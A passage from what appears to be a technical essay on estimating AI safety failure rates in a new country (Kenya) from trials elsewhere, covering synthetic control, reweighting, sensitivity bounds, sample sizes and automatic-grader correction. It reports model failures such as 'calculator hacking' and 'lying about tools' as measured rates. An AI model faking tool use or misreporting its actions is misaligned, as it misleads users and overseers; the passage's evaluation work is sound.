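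OpenAI could test a synthetic treatment group on the same data. It would sort WildChat into groups by language or topic and replay both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 on each group. It would then weight the groups so that their combined GPT-5.2 failure rates match those in a replay of production traffic, apply the same weights to the GPT-5.4 results, and compare the prediction with a GPT-5.4 replay of production traffic. Matching 20 categories instead of one unsafe rate would make false matches less likely. The test would need most of the million conversations, since a rate of 50 failures per 100,000 would give each of ten groups of 100,000 only about 50 failures.

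### New failures and old weights

Calculator hacking shows a weakness in any method that learns its weights from an older model's failures. Before GPT-5.1, the rate of calculator hacking was effectively zero everywhere, so any mix of countries would have matched Kenya. A company could match on other failures instead, but those may be unrelated to arithmetic.

Suppose the old model produces 40 harassing responses per 100,000 in Brazil, 80 in India and 50 in Kenya. The matching mix is 75% Brazil and 25% India. The new model adds calculator hacking, which occurs in 1% of conversations that need arithmetic. Such conversations make up 5% of the total in Brazil, 15% in India and 20% in Kenya, where many users are students. The mix predicts 75 cases per 100,000 in Kenya:

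0.75 × 50 + 0.25 × 150 = 75.

The true rate is 200. The match on harassment is perfect, and the forecast is too low by a factor of 2.7.

The transition assumption fails here because, among conversations that the old model handled properly, the new model's failure rate differs between the three countries. The assumption would hold if the company recorded which conversations need arithmetic, but it had no particular reason to do so before the new failure appeared.

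The problem remains even after a failure has been recorded. Calculator hacking rose from 11.0 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 35.2 with GPT-5.4. Assuming the two models faced the same mix of messages, at least 69% of GPT-5.4's cases would be new even if it repeated all of GPT-5.2's. Lying about tools rose by almost the same factor. For failures like these, the old model's cases are little help in predicting where the new model will fail.

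The old messages are much more useful than the old failures. Sheahan and Carroll found that GPT-5.1 produced calculator hacking on WildChat at a rate similar to its rate in deployment, even though people had written those messages more than a year before the model existed. OpenAI's automated search for new kinds of failure would also have found the problem in replays of GPT-5.1 before its release. These results support using source replays to find new failures before choosing which traits to weight by, as in the earlier browsing tool example.

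### Countries, customers and harm

OpenAI's study forecast failure rates only for ChatGPT traffic as a whole, not for any held-out country, language or group of users. An accurate overall forecast can hide a large local error. Suppose the forecast is 20 failures per 100,000 everywhere, but the true rate is 200 in a country that supplies 1% of the traffic. If the forecast is right everywhere else, the overall rate is 21.8, which is close to the forecast. OpenAI could break down its existing results by language without collecting new data.

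The study also provides no check for the business customers and outside developers whose traffic it left out. The Astra replay in OpenAI's September 2026 card has a similar gap. It covered 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, with 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI treats this as a signal about risk inside the company, not as a direct measure of safety elsewhere, because outside users' tasks differ from its employees'.

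OpenAI also doesn't expect the method to measure failures that happen less than once in 200,000 messages, which could include the most damaging ones.

The forecasts cover single responses, so they can't be used to check predictions of harm to users. Those in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) also leave out the filters applied after the model responds, so OpenAI expects fewer violations in the live service than the forecasts suggest. If those filters catch more in English than in Swahili, users in a Swahili-speaking country could see much more harmful text than users in an English-speaking country with the same forecast.

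## Checks, bounds and small samples from the target

OpenAI could check its forecasts only after it had released each model, but a company deciding whether to release in Kenya needs to know before release how wrong its estimate could be. Checks on existing data cost almost nothing, and bounds require only an argument about how different Kenya might be. Grading new Kenyan conversations costs more and exposes people to the candidate model, and a trial in another country costs the most.

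### Checks on data the company already has

The company can hide each source country's treatment arm in turn and predict it from the others, as in the microcredit test. With a synthetic treatment group, this is much the same as checking whether the countries' rates lie on a straight line. For weighting by traits, *Sensitivity Analysis when Generalizing Causal Effects from Multiple Studies* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes carrying each study's result to the target separately and testing whether the answers agree. Suppose Brazil, Nigeria and India predict Kenyan rates of 3.0%, 3.2% and 5.0%, each with a standard error of 0.3 points. The test statistic is 27, and chance alone would push it above 6 only one time in twenty, so at least one country's estimate must be wrong. The test requires each study to cover every kind of target user.

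Liu and colleagues warn that agreement among the estimates doesn't rule out a bias they all share. Hiding a source country doesn't rule it out either.

Another check is to look at the weights. Weights of 0.25 on Brazil and 0.75 on India give an effective number of countries of 1 / (0.25² + 0.75²) = 1.6, so the estimate depends mostly on India, and anything peculiar to the Indian trial largely carries over to the Kenyan figure. Negative weights mean the company is extrapolating beyond its sources.

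However, weights can be well spread even when the match is poor. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, reweighted one language model's stored responses to estimate how other models would score. After they smoothed the weights, the effective sample size was above 80% of the actual sample size for every model, but the estimates ranked pairs of models correctly only 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance. The original model had rarely written the kind of response that the other models typically write, and smoothing can't supply missing responses. Similarly, weights on users may all be close to one because the logs don't record the trait that matters, such as mixing English with Swahili.

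A more demanding check is to predict something the company already knows about Kenya. If all the countries moved from an older model to the current one last year, the company can choose weights using the older model's rates, predict the current model's rate in Kenya and compare the prediction with the recorded 8%. This tests the whole method on real Kenyan users, but only for last year's upgrade, so it would miss a failure caused by a browsing tool that only the candidate has.

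The company can also check an outcome that it didn't use to choose the weights. Suppose the current model refuses 4% of requests in Brazil and 8% in India, and the mix that matches Kenya's unsafe rate has a refusal rate of 7%. If Kenya's refusal rate is 15%, Kenyan users are asking for different things than users in the mix, even though the unsafe rates match. A good match on refusals would make the mix a more believable stand-in for Kenya under the current model, but it wouldn't test how the candidate model behaves there.

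### How far a broken transition assumption can move the estimate

No check on existing data can establish that the candidate responds to Kenyan conversations the same way it responds to the others. But the company can still calculate how far off its estimate would be for a given difference.

Let *a* be the share of the current model's failures that the candidate repeats, and *b* the share of the other conversations in which it fails. Write p for the current model's unsafe rate in Kenya. If the control arms match and the sources share the same *a* and *b*, then

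true rate − estimate = p × (a in Kenya − a in sources) + (1 − p) × (b in Kenya − b in sources).

The right-hand side is a weighted average of two gaps, so if neither gap is larger than d, the error can't be either. The same limit holds when the source countries differ from each other, as long as each is within d of Kenya and no weight is negative. With weights of −0.5 and 1.5, the limit doubles to 2d, because the two gaps can add up instead of averaging out.

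With p at 8%, a 10-point error in *a* changes the estimated Kenyan rate by 0.8 points, while a 10-point error in *b* changes it by 9.2. Uncertainty about the candidate's new failures therefore matters far more than uncertainty about its repeated ones, unless the latter is more than ten times as large. In the earlier example, the browsing tool raised *b* from 1% to 3% in Kenya, which produced an error of 0.92 × 2 = 1.84 points, just within the limit of 2.

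A company with a release threshold can calculate how large *b* would have to be to change its decision. If it will release only when the Kenyan rate is below 6%, the estimate of 4.92% leaves a margin of 1.08 points, so *b* could rise to about 2.2% before the decision changed, if *a* stayed the same. The company can ask its engineers whether new failures could plausibly be more than twice as common in Kenya as in the sources. Errors in held-out countries from past releases would help answer that.

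A mismatch between the control arms adds another error, equal to the gap between them multiplied by the difference between *a* and *b*. In the earlier example where Kenya's current rate was 14% and the closest mix had 10%, this is the whole error of 4 × 0.49 = 1.96 points.

### Bounds for weighted estimates

Weighting by traits needs a different kind of bound, because it doesn't use Kenyan outcomes. *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift* (Asiaee, Pal and colleagues, 2026) allows each outcome to be between 1/Λ and Λ times as common in the target as among source users with the same traits and treatment. When Λ is 1, this is the usual assumption that only the mix of traits differs.

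Their algorithm finds the highest possible average by sorting the outcomes and giving the largest ones as much weight as the rule allows. If Λ is 2 and the outcome is a severity score, the most severe third of conversations count double and the rest count half. Reversing the order gives the lowest possible average. The bounds are "sharp", meaning that every value between them is consistent with the data and the chosen Λ, so no analysis could narrow them without another assumption.

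For a fairly rare yes-or-no outcome, the range runs from the weighted estimate divided by Λ to the estimate multiplied by Λ. An estimate of 5% with Λ = 2 gives a range from 2.5% to 10%. If the company knows that the current model's rate in Kenya is 8%, it can't conclude that the candidate is safer, because 8% is within that range. It could conclude that only if Λ were below 8/5, or 1.6.

Asiaee and colleagues simulated trials in which an unrecorded trait differed between the trial and the target. As the trial grew from 200 people to 5,000, the coverage of the ordinary 95% interval fell from about 50% to under 10%, because the interval was shrinking around the wrong value. In a simulation with 500 people in the trial, the sharp bounds contained the true effect 98% of the time at Λ = 1.4 and always at Λ = 2. At Λ = 2, they were more than three times as wide as the ordinary interval, but a fifth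 as wide as bounds based only on a limited range of outcomes.

The bounds allow for differences between populations but not for sampling error, which the company has to add. If a failure never appeared in the sources, multiplying its observed rate by Λ gives an upper bound of zero, which is falsely reassuring. After no failures in 10,000 source conversations, the company should instead multiply the upper confidence limit, about 0.03%, by Λ. Even this bound doesn't cover a failure that can't happen in the source countries, such as one that occurs only on Kenyan websites.

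### Choosing a plausible size for the difference

Λ is a judgement, and the data don't contain its true value. Earlier methods ask for judgements that may be easier to make.

In Dahabreh and colleagues' method, the analyst directly states how much outcomes differ between source and target for each kind of person, then corrects the estimate by that amount. In the earlier example, crisis chats made up 40% of Kenyan conversations and the weighted estimate was 3.0%. If the company thinks missing helplines could add up to 6 percentage points to the unsafe rate in crisis chats, the Kenyan rate could be as high as 3.0% + 0.4 × 6 = 5.4%. This approach is easy to explain, but Huang (2022) points out in *Sensitivity Analysis in the Generalization of Experimental Results* that the correction works only if the analyst has described the bias correctly.

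Nie, Imbens and Wager (2021), in *Covariate Balancing Sensitivity Analysis for Extrapolating Randomized Trials across Locations*, put the limit on the unrecorded trait instead of the outcome. They suppose that, among people with the same recorded traits, any value of the unrecorded trait is at most Γ times as common in one place as in the other. They search for the worst case, but require the reweighted sample to keep matching the target's recorded traits. Without that requirement, the worst case might include far more young people than the target has, even though the analyst knows the target's ages. They tested the method on welfare-to-work trials in Los Angeles and Riverside, using each to predict the other. The requirement noticeably narrowed the bounds, which contained the actual result once Γ was large enough. The requirement helps less with rare failures, because doubling the weight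 of a few unsafe conversations hardly changes the mix of traits.

Huang breaks the error from an omitted trait into parts:

error = ρ × √(var(w) × R² / (1 − R²) × σ²).

Here w stands for the weights the company used. R² is the share of the variation in the ideal weights that comes from the omitted trait, and ρ is the correlation between the errors in the weights and the effect of the treatment on each person. σ² is the variance of that effect. To study the candidate's unsafe rate, the company can replace the effect with the outcome. In the crisis-chat example, var(w) is 1 and σ is about 12 points, so an R² of 0.5 and a correlation of only 0.2 would produce an error of 2.4 points, which is large next to an estimate of 3.0%. When failures are rare, an omitted trait can seriously bias the estimate even if it doesn't predict them well.

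Few people have intuitions about R² or ρ, so Huang compares the omitted trait with recorded ones. In her example, she uses a job-training trial's results for 636 women in Omaha to estimate the gain in earnings at 15 other sites. Weighting raised the estimate from $1,110 to $1,360, but nobody had measured motivation. She suggests leaving out a recorded trait, such as education, to see how much the estimate changes, then asking whether motivation could matter more than that. In the crisis-chat example, leaving out the type of chat lowers the estimate from 3.0% to 1.5%. For the true rate to be 5.4%, an omitted trait would have to cause 1.6 times as much error.

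The table applies these judgements to the same weighted estimate of 3.0%.

| What the company assumes about Kenya | Possible unsafe rate |
|---|---|
| Crisis chats are up to 6 points riskier than in the sources | 3.0% to 5.4% |
| Unsafe outcomes are at most twice and at least half as common within each type of chat | 1.5% to 6.0% |
| An omitted trait matters as much as the type of chat | 1.5% to 4.5% |

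If the true rate is 5.4%, the last range doesn't include it. *Sensitivity Analysis for Clustered Observational Studies* (2025) cautions that comparisons with recorded traits can't rule out omitted ones. A company that never recorded whether people mix languages has no reason to think that mixing matters no more than age or topic.

### How many Kenyan conversations are enough

At some point it is cheaper to collect data in Kenya than to argue about it. To estimate a rate p to within h either way with 95% confidence, the company needs about

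n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / h²

independent conversations. For a rate of 5% and a margin of 2 points, that is 456. Halving the margin to 1 point takes four times as many, about 1,825.

The sample size of 456 assumes that the conversations are independent. If each user contributes ten conversations and the correlation between conversations by the same user is 0.1, the company needs 1.9 times as many, or roughly 870 conversations from 87 people. Sampling one conversation from each of 456 randomly chosen users would give the same precision with less grading but more recruiting. The company also has to consider that, at a 5% unsafe rate, about 23 of those 456 conversations would be unsafe, and that they would involve real people if replay isn't adequate.

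Rare failures require much larger samples. If a failure occurs in 0.003% of conversations, or 3 in 100,000, the company needs about 100,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it even once, and about 500,000 to estimate the rate to within half its value. If a sample of 456 conversations contains no failures, the company can conclude only that the rate is probably below 0.7%, which is more than 200 times higher than 0.003%. The company can therefore use a small Kenyan sample to answer questions about common failures, but can learn almost nothing from it about a rare catastrophic one.

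### Testing a prediction with a small graded sample

A small sample can also test an estimate that the company has carried over from elsewhere. Landesberg and Narayan developed such a test for a different purpose. Careful grades are expensive, so they collect them for some of one model's responses and fit a formula, f, that predicts the careful grade from a cheap automatic grader's score. They then use f to evaluate other models. For each new model, they recommend getting 50 to 200 careful grades and calculating

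average of Y − f(S, X),

where Y is the careful grade, S is the cheap score and X is other information, such as the length of the response. This is the mean transport test. If the average differs from zero by more than chance allows, the formula is biased for that model.

The experiment used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models. The formula came from one version of Llama 3.3 70B. It passed the check when applied to an identical copy, a larger model and the same model with a different prompt. It failed on a version told to be unhelpful, overestimating its quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. That error is very large, and the experiment had careful grades for a quarter of the responses, so the result doesn't show that 50 to 200 grades would catch a subtle error. GPT-5 supplied the careful grades, so the experiment also doesn't show how well the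 formula would predict human judgements.

Every model in that experiment answered the same prompts. Landesberg and Narayan list user segments among the test's possible uses, but they tried it only on changes of model. A company would have to change several things to use the test for Kenya.

The formula would be the company's prediction for the candidate, fitted in the source countries, and the sample would have to come from Kenyans using the candidate. The sample should be drawn at random from expected users, and the chance-error calculation should treat each user's conversations as a group. The careful graders need to understand Swahili and local circumstances. If they miss the same failures as the source graders did, the average can be zero while both are wrong.

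The sample also needs to be larger. In the browsing example, the predicted rate was 4.92% and the true rate was 6.76%. With 200 graded conversations, the test would detect that error only about a quarter of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 1,200 conversations, even if the prediction had no sampling error. A company that treated a pass on 200 conversations as proof would usually approve the wrong estimate. It would do better to report a confidence interval for the error and check whether every value in the interval is tolerable.

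An average error of zero can also hide errors that cancel out, for example between English and Swahili conversations. Landesberg and Narayan recommend separate tests for subgroups where fairness is a concern, but each subgroup needs its own sample.

### Automatic graders in a new population

The formula can also give wrong estimates when the unsafe rate differs between user populations. Suppose an automatic grader flags 90% of unsafe conversations and 2% of safe ones in every country. A flagged conversation then has a 48% chance of being unsafe in a country where 2% of conversations are unsafe, and an 80% chance in one where 8% are. A formula fitted in the first country would estimate an unsafe rate of 4.5% in the second instead of 8%, although the grader works equally well in both. Carefully grading about 200 conversations from the second country would reveal this error four times in five.

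The company could avoid the error by using the grader's known mistakes directly:

unsafe rate = (share flagged − 2%) / (90% − 2%).

In the second country the grader flags 9.04% of conversations, which the older correction converts to the correct 8%. Landesberg and Narayan found that this correction stayed nearly unbiased when the balance of outcomes differed between the fitting data and the test data. Their own formula became biased in proportion to the difference, but was much more precise when the balance stayed the same. The older correction is the safer starting point for a new country, where the main concern is a different unsafe rate. It still requires the grader to catch the same share of failures in Swahili as in English, which the company has to check by hand.

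### Correcting the estimate

If the test finds an error, the company can add the average error to its prediction. Landesberg and Narayan prefer to refit the formula with data from the new setting where possible, because adding a constant corrects only the overall average.

For unsafe rates, this correction can leave the source trials contributing nothing to the estimate. If the prediction is 4.92% for every Kenyan conversation and 7% of the graded sample is unsafe, the average error is 2.08 points and the corrected estimate is 7%, which is just the sample's rate. Predictions based on traits that predict individual failures poorly give almost the same result. An automatic grader can do better because it reads the conversation itself.

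Averaging the two estimates uses information from both. Suppose that in past releases, predictions for held-out countries were typically off by about 1 point beyond sampling error. The prediction of 4.92% then has a standard error of about 1.0 point, and the estimate from a Kenyan sample of 456 with a 7% unsafe rate has a standard error of 1.2 points. Weighting each by its precision gives 5.8%, with a standard error of 0.8 points, which is as precise as a sample of more than a thousand Kenyan conversations. If Kenya is much less like the sources than the held-out countries were, the average will be too close to the prediction, so the company should also report the Kenyan sample's own rate.

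### Choosing which populations to test

Before choosing countries, the company has to decide who counts as the target. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants and weighted their answers in several ways. Using the general adult population as the target, instead of people who use AI, moved four estimates by an average of 3.6 percentage points, while the other weighting choices moved them by 0.6 to 1.6 points. With the wrong target, the share of people who mainly use ChatGPT fell from 58% to 52%. These estimates aren't safety outcomes, but the same mistake is easy to make with an unsafe rate. A Kenyan census, for example, covers all Kenyans, most of whom may never use the assistant. Even a perfect list of users would be the wrong target for a rate per conversation if a tenth of the users had half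 of the conversations.

The choice of test countries determines which targets a weighted mix can match. Egami and Lee's synthetic purposive sampling selects sites so that weighted averages of them come as close as possible to the sites left out. Synthetic control normally takes the comparison groups as given, whereas this method uses the same idea to decide where to run the study.

Suppose the current model has two common kinds of failure, misread slang and wrong helpline numbers. The company could run trials in three countries.

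| | Slang failures | Helpline failures |
|---|---|---|
| Country A | 1% | 1% |
| Country B | 7% | 1% |
| Country C | 1% | 7% |

On a graph of the two rates, the three countries form the corners of a triangle, and non-negative weights can match any target inside it. An equal mix matches a country with rates of 3% and 3%. A country with rates of 5% and 5% is outside the triangle, because matching it would require a weight of −1/3 on A. If all three countries had rates near 3% and 3%, the triangle would be so small that the weights could match almost no targets, however many conversations the company graded in each country.

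The trial countries should differ in more than their past failure rates. If the candidate adds a browsing tool, the company should include countries where people browse a lot and countries where they hardly browse, even if the current model's unsafe rates are the same in both. A company that can afford a fourth trial should run it in a country inside the triangle, so that it can hold that country out and predict its result from the other three.

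*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* asks researchers to state what further evidence they would need to extend a result to other people. The company can use the triangle to answer this before it knows where it will launch next. If the country is inside the triangle, the company needs the current model's failure rates by kind and a graded sample from that country large enough to detect an error that would change the decision. If the country is outside, the company should plan another trial or rely on local data alone.
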